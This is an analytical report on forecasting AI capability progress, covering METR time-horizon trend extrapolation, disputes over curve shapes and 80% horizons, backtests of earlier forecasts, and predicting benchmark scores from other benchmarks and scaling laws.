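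Most of these studies split the problem in other ways. The draft by Armstrong and colleagues describes forecasts of air travel that added up separate predictions for 179 American airports and had about half the error of a single forecast for the total. Seven teams of experts who estimated how long projects would take had errors 49% smaller when they added up estimates for the parts. In three experiments, people guessed quantities such as the amount of mail the US Postal Service handled the previous year. Splitting each question into factors and multiplying the guesses reduced the typical error by 36% to 67%.

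Armstrong and colleagues attribute such gains partly to errors cancelling out. If a forecaster is too high for some airports and too low for others, the forecast of the total is more accurate than the individual forecasts. This effect can be large. In Zarnowitz's GNP data, one set of forecasts missed the yearly percentage change in private investment by 11.7 points on average, but the change in total GNP by only 1.9. He warns that such a forecast can be "good for the wrong reasons".

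This argument is much weaker when a forecast is split into just level and change. With only two parts, errors have less opportunity to cancel, and if both parts are estimated from the same series, their errors tend to be in the same direction. Using different sources for the two parts would reduce that problem, but the airport and project studies don't test this.

The other argument for decomposition, that each part can have its own data and method, applies better here. Armstrong and colleagues expect decomposition to help most when uncertainty is high. The hotel study fits this, since the survey was poor and the model added new information. If the starting figure is already accurate, there is little to gain. Armstrong and colleagues' draft lists 150 comparisons for 28 guidelines of many kinds, and none goes against a guideline. That unanimity is a reason for some caution, since Cole's much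 smaller study contains several cases in which better data made a forecast worse.

### Why economists treat nowcasting as its own task

Economists would need nowcasts even if nobody forecast anything, because governments and central banks have to act before the official figures are complete. Castle and colleagues call an estimate made during the quarter a nowcast, and one made at its end or shortly afterwards, while the detailed figures are still incomplete, a "flash estimate". For its preliminary GDP estimate, the UK's statistical office could use only information that arrived within 24 days of the end of the quarter. By then only some parts of the economy had reported, and the missing parts differed from one quarter to the next.

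A nowcaster therefore has to combine known figures with estimates of the missing ones, a task that doesn't arise in pure forecasting. If retail sales are known for two months of a quarter, the nowcaster needs to estimate only the third, and can check the estimate against road traffic, energy use, air passenger numbers, or internet searches from that month. Someone forecasting next year's sales has no such data for that year. Castle and Hendry made this point in the title of an earlier paper with Nicholas Fawcett, *Nowcasting Is Not Just Contemporaneous Forecasting* (2009).

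The latest published figure is also not always the best estimate of the present. Castle and colleagues cite a finding by Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright that revisions to GDP were quite large in all the G7 countries and fairly predictable in the UK. If a forecaster can predict part of a revision, correcting the first figure before using it will improve the forecast.

This work is more urgent when the economy shifts suddenly. Castle and colleagues check for such shifts in every component of GDP by comparing each new figure with a forecast made beforehand. If the published components are far below their forecasts, the nowcaster lowers the estimates for related components that have not yet been published. A model of total GDP alone could not make this correction, because it would have no published total to compare with its forecast.

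The methods still overlap a good deal. The missing components are themselves forecast, and Castle and colleagues take much of their approach to shifts from forecasting research.

### A test with AI data

Researchers could run the hotel test on AI time horizons, using METR's original task suite as the preliminary figures and Time Horizon 1.1 as the revised ones. METR has measured 14 models on both. For each past date, a forecaster would take only what was public at the time and make three forecasts of later frontier models:

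| Forecast | Starting level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| A | Latest published horizon | Past growth rate |
| B | Nowcast from the horizon and other evidence, such as ECI scores | Same as A |
| C | A single model, such as a Kalman filter, estimates both from all the data used in B | From the same model |

A and B differ only in their starting level, as in Tessier and Armstrong's comparison. B and C use the same data, so comparing them would show whether estimating the two parts separately helps. Neither the camera study nor the hotel study tested this.

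The example of GPT-5 suggests how much a better starting estimate might improve a forecast. Its horizon was 138 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months later with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for that date from each starting estimate.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
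|---|---|---|
| 138 minutes | 4.2 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 214 minutes | 6.5 hours | 10.1 hours |

Correcting the starting level would have helped as much as correcting the growth rate. But METR did not publish the 214-minute figure until January 2026, so a nowcast made in August 2025 would probably have captured only part of this gain. This comparison also uses only one pair of models, chosen with hindsight.

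To avoid the weaknesses of the hotel study in a proper test, the forecaster should fix the weights in the nowcast beforehand, as Armstrong did, and report results by starting model as well as by distance. Otherwise, the effect of one badly measured model could be mistaken for an effect of distance. Many of the forecasts would still overlap because there are so few models.

Scoring would be harder than it was for hotels because no census of AI capability exists. The Department of Commerce could check its surveys against business censuses in 1958, 1963 and 1967. METR's newer suite is a larger sample of similar tasks, so scoring against it would not reveal any fault it shares with the original. A nowcast that corrected such a fault, for instance by using evidence from real work, could be closer to the truth and still score worse.

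## How well does extrapolating a trend predict AI progress?

Extending the long-run trend in METR's time horizons would have underestimated the best AI models of 2025 and early 2026. Extending the faster trend since 2024 would have come closer, though its predictions would still have been mostly too low. Forecasters couldn't be sure which trend to extend, because quite different curves fit the past data about equally well.

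### From separate estimates to a trend line

Trend extrapolation usually takes two steps. The forecaster estimates a value for each AI system, such as its 50% time horizon, and then fits a line through the values of the frontier systems by release date. METR fits its line only to models that were the best available when they came out:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

If dates are measured in days, the doubling time is 1/b days. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, in which the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year.

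METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, so it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) object in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR took this as strong evidence of exponential growth after comparing few other curves. An R² that high is weaker evidence of exponential growth than it looks, because horizons had risen from about a second to about an hour, and almost any curve that climbs steadily over the whole period would account for most of the variation.

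The forecast also depends on which years the forecaster includes. The table gives the doubling times that METR published in January 2026, with 95% intervals where available. The last two columns use the newer doubling times to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. They show the horizon expected in September 2026 and the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month.

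| Data from | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | September 2026 | One working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 15 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 48 hours | February 2027 |

All three forecasts start from the same model and assume exponential growth, yet they put month-long tasks up to 17 months apart.

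A trend fitted over a long window includes more models but may average over a change of pace, while a short window tracks the recent pace using only a few noisy estimates. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. By the following January, METR's fit to all models since 2024 gave 109 days on the original suite, shorter than either of those figures. Part of the difference may come from the method, but a couple of strong new models can easily change a short trend this much.

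A trend fitted to a long period changes little when new results are added. The writer Dror Poleg reports METR's doubling times from a results file with data up to April 2026, including the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time is about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, almost the same as before. If growth has sped up, a line fitted to all the data will keep underestimating progress for years.

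Two other sets of estimates make it less likely that the faster pace comes only from METR's choice of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) finds doubling times of two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and software, so a four-month doubling time on METR's own tasks is not unusual. Ho and colleagues convert their capability scores into time horizons and get growth of 7.6 times a year, or a doubling about every four months. These estimates share some models and benchmarks with the one from METR's own tasks, so they are not fully independent of it.

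The faster pace may also be temporary. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, attributes it to developers' rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, developers can no longer increase that spending so quickly, so the post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. On this view, the trend from the short window describes current progress correctly but would overestimate progress in a long forecast.

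### Four curves that fit the same past

Even with the window fixed, the forecaster has to choose a shape. Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how much METR's results can say about that choice. METR fits its trend as if the estimated horizons were exact, although it allows for their uncertainty with a bootstrap. Moss instead estimated the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together:

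ability = f(release date) + the model's own deviation

difficulty = a + b × log(human time) + the task's own deviation

The deviations let models released on the same day differ in ability and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss tried four shapes for f. The linear one corresponds to METR's exponential growth in the horizon, and the saturating one levels off. The quadratic and the power law both turned out superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before.

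Moss fitted each shape to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, which then ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. All four shapes predicted passes and failures equally well, with a Brier score of about 0.067. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so lower is better. Their cross-validation scores, which measure how well each shape predicts results left out of the fit, differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them.

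Their forecasts differed far more. The linear shape reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic one in November 2027. The saturating shape almost never reaches it.

This kind of cross-validation can't show which curve forecasts best, because it predicts held-out results from other results in the same period, often including those of later models. A forecaster has to predict results for models released after all those in the data, for which the curves give different predictions.

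Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original study, replied that METR's data go back to 2019. He guessed that the linear shape and a slightly steeper power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then combined the two task suites and refitted all four curves, which brought their cross-validation scores closer together, to within about 3 points. No single smooth curve fit the bend around 2024 very well, and Moss did not test a line with a break there.

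More historical data therefore mostly shows that the pace has changed at least once, without identifying the shape of the trend. That change makes any smooth curve less trustworthy.

### What an 80% horizon means

Moss and METR's researchers also disagreed about the current 80% horizon. In Moss's model, tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so the horizon can be defined in two ways. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

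| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moss, typical | 21 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| METR | 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Moss, marginal | 0.8 minutes | 5 minutes |

The two definitions agree at 50% success. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the useful one, and at first thought METR was calculating something close to the typical horizon. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to marginal, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, both hard and easy. Moss conceded the error but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition exactly.

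Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Moss that the marginal definition is correct. But Barry's joint model, which uses that definition, gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, whereas Moss's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is about an eighth of METR's. Barry suspects that the difference comes from the human completion times. Many tasks have only an estimated time, and Moss's model treats the errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. This exaggerates the spread between tasks and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry measures the spread only on tasks that people have completed, which seems better for defining a horizon but leaves few long tasks.

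This dispute over the present level affects forecasts about as much as the choice between the linear and quadratic curves. Changing the definition moves the forecast date for reaching a one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months, while the two curves give dates 10 months apart at 50% success.

### The case for levelling off

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. In February 2026, they fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, to 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

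horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, which the fit dates to June 6, 2025. METR had argued that any inflection was far in the future. The longest horizons around June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the scale used to fit the curve. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimises them in the logarithm of the horizon. A curve that puts GPT-4's 5-minute horizon at 1 minute is wrong by a factor of five but off by only 4 minutes, so the few strongest models determine a fit made in minutes. On a logarithmic scale, any logistic curve is steepest at the start and flattens from then on, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before.

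METR doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown. It explains on its chart page that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

The other model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* offers an explanation for a plateau. It multiplies two sources of ability:

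horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" stands for gains from larger models and more data, and "reasoning" for gains from training models to work through problems step by step. Reasoning counts only for models with that training. Each source follows its own logistic curve. If reasoning improves quickly just as base ability flattens, the product can look exponential for years even though neither will keep growing. The fit puts the inflection in base ability in November 2024 and the one in reasoning on June 6, 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off unless a new breakthrough drives further growth.

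Ge and colleagues compare the models by their mean squared error in minutes. The error is 27 for the simple logistic curve, 204 for the two-part model, 340 for METR's exponential and 2,875 for a version of the two-part model in which both sources grow exponentially. These errors are a poor guide to which shape is right. The exponential two-part model could match METR's curve almost exactly with γ₂ close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times as large. This can happen because the models were fitted in different ways. METR's fit minimises errors in the logarithm, the two-part fits maximise the likelihood of individual passes and failures, and only the simple logistic fit minimises the error used for the comparison.

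All the comparisons are also in-sample, meaning they judge the fits on the same data used to produce them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

Later measurements are strong evidence against the simple curve. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite at 289 minutes, above the curve's implied ceiling of 200 minutes, although the interval for that estimate began at 110 minutes. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came from the newer suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the original. The 200-minute ceiling might therefore correspond to about 5 hours on the newer suite, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is far above that adjusted ceiling.

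The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast differs from METR's only after July 2026, and by then METR's old suite could no longer measure the best models. The limited evidence available points away from a plateau. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based partly on unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" in public models too.

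A defender of the two-part model could reply that a new source of growth has arrived. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in research, while Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. But if any continued growth can count as a new breakthrough, the model predicts a plateau only if no breakthrough happens, and a forecaster still has to estimate how likely one is.

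### What happened after the forecasts

A fair test of extrapolation makes the forecast using only data from before some past date. Ho and colleagues tested their capability scores this way by fitting a straight line to the frontier models released before September 2024 and extending it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that then advanced the frontier, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a reasoning model, and nothing in the earlier scores showed that reasoning training was about to spread.

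Ho and colleagues chose that cutoff because it was as close to the worst case for their method as they could find, so a small miss is a fairly good result. The forecast missed the rate of growth by more than it missed the level. They estimate that the growth rate almost doubled in April 2024, so a forecaster who extended the earlier rate would have expected only about half of the later gain. A stricter backtest would also recalculate the old models' scores using only the benchmark results available at the time, because later results affect those scores.

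METR's forecasts have a similar record. In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors wrote in a note for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study was published. Doubling every seven months would have meant 2.4-fold growth in that time, and doubling every four months would have meant 4.8-fold growth.

The next table breaks this down by model. A forecaster in early 2025 could reasonably have chosen either pace, because the original study gave seven months as the long-run figure and four months as a possible recent one. The horizons come from Time Horizon 1.1, so the starting values are better than those a forecaster had at the time.

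| Start | Forecast for | At 7 months | At 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (1.0 h) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 h | 2.5 h | 3.6 h |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 h | 4.7 h | 5.3 h |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 h | 7.2 h | 12.0 h |
| o3, April 2025 (2.0 h) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.2 h | 7.1 h | 5.3 h |
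| o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 h | 10.8 h | 12.0 h |

The seven-month forecast is too low every time, and the four-month forecast is too low four times out of five. Starting from o3 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet improves the forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 at either pace, but it changes the four-month forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 from slightly too low to clearly too high. The two starting models came out less than two months apart.

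Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a particularly uncertain starting point, because the interval for its time horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but on none that take two to four. A horizon of one hour is a compromise between those results. If its true horizon was 106 minutes, doubling every four months gives 12.7 hours in February 2026, almost exactly what METR measured.

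The end point is uncertain too, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the errors in the start and end points are unrelated and roughly normal on a log scale, the standard error of the measured change is about one doubling. The seven-month forecast of 3.1 hours is almost two doublings too low, and the four-month forecast of 7.2 hours is 0.7 doublings too low. So the result is fairly strong evidence against the slower pace and fits the faster one well enough.

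METR also corrected its fitting procedure between the two estimates. The 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came before this change, but METR found that the correction had little effect on older models. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. Counting only private tasks lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is what the four-month pace predicts. Even METR's lowest alternative estimate, 5 hours 20 minutes, implies a doubling time of 4.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well under seven months.

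The five rows share two starting models and three outcomes, so they are far fewer than five independent tests. They also cover only a single year of fast progress. A systematic backtest would refit the trend at every past date, including in periods of slower growth, and score each window and curve over the same forecast distances.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the horizon for the end of the year. She calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but raised her median to 24 to allow for a faster recent pace, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks METR had measured 12 hours, and by May it had a lower bound of 16. If the second-hand figure of about a working week (40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra is right, the frontier had reached her 80th percentile by September. That figure is also between the 24 and 48 hours extrapolated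 from the two shorter windows for that month, and well above the 15 hours extrapolated from the full record.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some expectations have also been too high. Before GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

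*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, projected a superexponential curve for the 80% horizon. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another LessWrong user replied that the curve reached 4 hours by the end of the year and called the result strong evidence against the curve. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in November was 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the forecast.

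But METR's chart, as Naam describes it, shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The forecast was therefore off by a factor of almost six at the end of 2025, but only a few months early. A fair score should report both errors, because when growth is this fast, a forecast can be far off in level even if it is close in date.

### Trends on benchmarks and trends at work

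All these tests compare a forecast of benchmark results with later benchmark results. Naam instead estimates horizons for real work, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff. At 80% success, he estimates horizons of about 16 minutes in OpenAI and 9 minutes in Google. Benchmark extrapolations give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

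A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by about five doublings, but slower growth would be a more serious problem. However, four months is too short to measure a growth rate well, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustments for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The mix of tasks can also change. If researchers give better models messier jobs of the same length, the horizon at work will grow more slowly than the models improve.

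## Can benchmark results predict performance on other tasks and later systems?

A system's scores on some benchmarks predict its score on another benchmark at the same date fairly well, but they predict the scores of later systems much less well. The first prediction estimates where a system stands and the second is a forecast, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. Scores on two benchmarks can be closely related at one date without indicating how either will change.

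Suppose the score on some target benchmark depends on a system's general capability C through a curve g. For an existing system, an evaluator can measure C on other benchmarks and read off g(C). For a system that will appear next year, the forecaster has to predict C as well. If the errors are small:

forecast error = error in the curve g + slope of g × error in the predicted C

A test on existing systems checks only the error in g. Even a perfect curve leaves the other error untouched.

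### From one benchmark to another

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability score, which they estimate from many benchmarks together, predicts METR's time horizons. They took the models that have both figures, fitted a line to about 60% of them chosen at random, and checked it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85. The table compares the formula's results for five models with METR's estimates on its original task suite. The data used to fit the line may include some of these models, so the comparison is not an independent test of the fit.

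| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 min | 109 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

Single benchmarks did worse. Of the 38 in the data, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's results, too few to test. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in Python software, had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time. This is odd, since METR's tasks are also mostly software. With so few models in common, one or two specialised ones may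 have distorted the fit.

Combining benchmarks evens out such specialisation, but the combined score predicts results poorly where a model's strengths are uneven. Claude models do better than predicted on coding and worse on images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which found that adding a second number describes models' results better. He called this number "Claudiness", and it measures how far a model combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

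Jo and Wilson describe models from educational testing that would explain such misses. In one version, each question requires certain skills, and a test-taker who lacks any one of them will usually get the question wrong, even if their other skills are strong. An AI system that reasons well but sees badly would then do worse on image tasks than its average score suggests. If a task depends on an unusual skill, a closely related benchmark probably predicts performance better than a general index.

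Ho and colleagues also use their line to convert their expected capability score for October 2028, about 4.4, into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are probably round-the-clock weeks, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is nearly a working year. The best model in the table above had a horizon of two or three hours, so the conversion assumes that the line stays straight while horizons grow several hundredfold. An R² from models up to GPT-5 can't support that assumption.

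### When a test on later models is still not a forecast

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did much of the early work on predicting one benchmark from others. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying numbers that could reproduce most of the scores. The first, PC-1 (for "first principal component"), is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmark scores and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%.

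They then predicted how well models would do as agents, on tasks that take many steps. They fitted a curve using only weaker models, and it accurately predicted the agent scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from those two models' results on ordinary benchmarks. In May 2024 they also published fitted curves for other tasks. By September they had tested these curves on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the curves predicted their performance well.

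The curves were published in advance, but each prediction required the new model's own scores on standard benchmarks. Nobody could use the curve to predict Llama 3.1 405B's performance on other tasks until that model had been built and tested. The result is good evidence that the relationship between benchmarks stays stable as models improve, but it doesn't help predict when a model of a given strength will arrive.

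### Forecasting in two steps

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added the missing step. They first predict a general capability score from a model's release date or training compute, and then predict the target benchmark from that score:

capability = c × date + d

benchmark score = σ(e × capability + f)

They fit the first line only to frontier models, because they want to forecast the frontier. They fit the second curve to all models, assuming that strong and weak models share the same relationship between capability and score. This gives the second step more data than fitting frontier scores directly against dates would.

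They tried both PC-1 and Elo, a rating system from chess, as the capability score. The website Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two AI models, asks which they prefer, and computes Elo ratings from the votes. Elo ratings don't saturate, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool.

The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues split the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

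| Intermediate score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They also tested the second step alone by giving the fitted curve each later model's actual capability score. The error was then 6.8 points using PC-1 and 8.0 using Elo, compared with 10.2 using training compute and 14.6 using release date.

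Elo was thus a good predictor of benchmark scores when the forecaster already knew a model's rating. But when the forecaster predicted the rating from training compute, the error was the largest of all six methods, and worse than leaving Elo out. Release date was the worst predictor of an individual model's score, because weak and strong models come out every month, but it was the best starting point for forecasting the frontier. The two tests cover different sets of models, so their errors are not directly comparable, and the frontier test had few data points, but the results still show that the best method for one task may be a poor choice for the other.

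Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the backtest says little about forecasts a year ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published such forecasts in February 2025, using release date and Elo. They chose Elo over the slightly more accurate PC-1 because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating, while many lack benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation: a simple harness that they used for every model, and the best public result with any harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their harness but 62% with the best public one.

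Two later sources allow a check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports results for many models run in the same simple harness.

| Benchmark | Harness | Forecast for January 2026 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 76.8% (February 2026) |
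| SWE-bench Verified | Best public | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Best public | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | METR's | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Three of the four forecasts were too low. The errors on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness (23 points) and on Cybench (16 points) were well above the 9.5 points in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI systems to reach the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, a score of 1, around December 2026 (95% interval August 2025 to May 2033). The measured score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, but it suggests that systems reached the baseline about a year earlier than expected. That date is inside the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years and so rules out very little.

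The only forecast that was too high was for the best public score on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* also overestimated this score, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best system reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Under the two-step method, the log-odds of success rise linearly with the date, so Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts of 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028 imply that models with the simple harness would reach 76.8% around January 2027, nearly a year later than they did. Models also passed 90% earlier than forecast. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on September 1, 2026, again with a simple harness.

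Pimpale and colleagues had warned of one likely cause. Nearly all their data came from models that improved through more pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. Reasoning models had only recently appeared, with OpenAI's o1, and the method did not account for them.

Better software may also explain part of the gap. Their harness gave the model three tools and stopped it after 50 messages. Willison's figures come from a different harness, although SWE-bench describes it as a minimal loop with no special structure. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its own harness, environments and token limits for this benchmark in February 2026 (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

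We can't tell from the published scores which step failed. Elo ratings may have risen faster than the line, or models with a given rating may have become better at coding than before. Someone scoring the forecast could find out by putting the later models' actual ratings into the second curve. If the predictions became accurate, the Elo forecast was wrong. If they stayed too low, the relationship between Elo and coding had changed, and a better Elo forecast would not have helped.

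### Predicting scores from training

Developers can also train a series of small models and extrapolate from their results to a large one. This works well for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text and falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. Test scores improve less smoothly. Pimpale and colleagues describe a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that the computing power used in training could predict the overall score on a large collection of language tasks but not the scores on individual tasks.

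*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted test scores from pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a usable trend.

The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose steadily in one study but went up and down in the other, which had used fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models. Irregular results therefore don't always mean a task is unpredictable, but a developer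 needs to check each task in its own set-up before trusting an extrapolation.

Later work has identified some conditions under which prediction succeeds. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have matching capabilities, even if their size and architecture differ. Successive frontier models rarely meet that condition, because developers change the data between generations.

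*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's test accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual pieces of text. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard logistic curve, and it worked on model families that were not in its training data. Because it needs results that a model has already produced, it is more useful to a developer partway through training than to an outsider trying to predict next year's systems.

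### The flat ends of the curve

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows. Forecasts are least reliable before the steep section of the curve, such as when the best system solves about 5% of the problems on a new benchmark and a forecaster wants to predict the best score a year later.

The forecaster doesn't yet know how steep the curve is. In Ho and colleagues' model, the log-odds of success equal α(C − D), where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A score of 5% fixes this product at −2.94. It doesn't show whether the best system is far below the benchmark's difficulty on a shallow curve or just below it on a steep one. If capability grows by 0.55 units over the year, in line with their estimate for the frontier, the forecast depends on α:

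| Slope α | Score today | Forecast for a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 93% |

All three curves fit the starting score equally well. Scores from weaker models could help to choose between the curves, but they are close to zero too. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If it does, it will predict that models reach a given score later than they actually do.

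Low scores also give little information because they depend on so few solved problems. If a benchmark has n problems and a system solves a share p of them, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 50 problems, that is 0.28 at a score of 50% but 0.65 at 5%, where the result depends on two or three solved problems. A single new model can then raise the best score sharply. The best score on FrontierMath went from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's o3 and was 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

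Near the top of a benchmark's scale, the next system's score is easy to predict because it will be close to 100%, but the score is of little use for predicting anything else. For a system that solves 49 of 50 problems, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1.0. A slightly better system and a vastly better one could both solve all 50.

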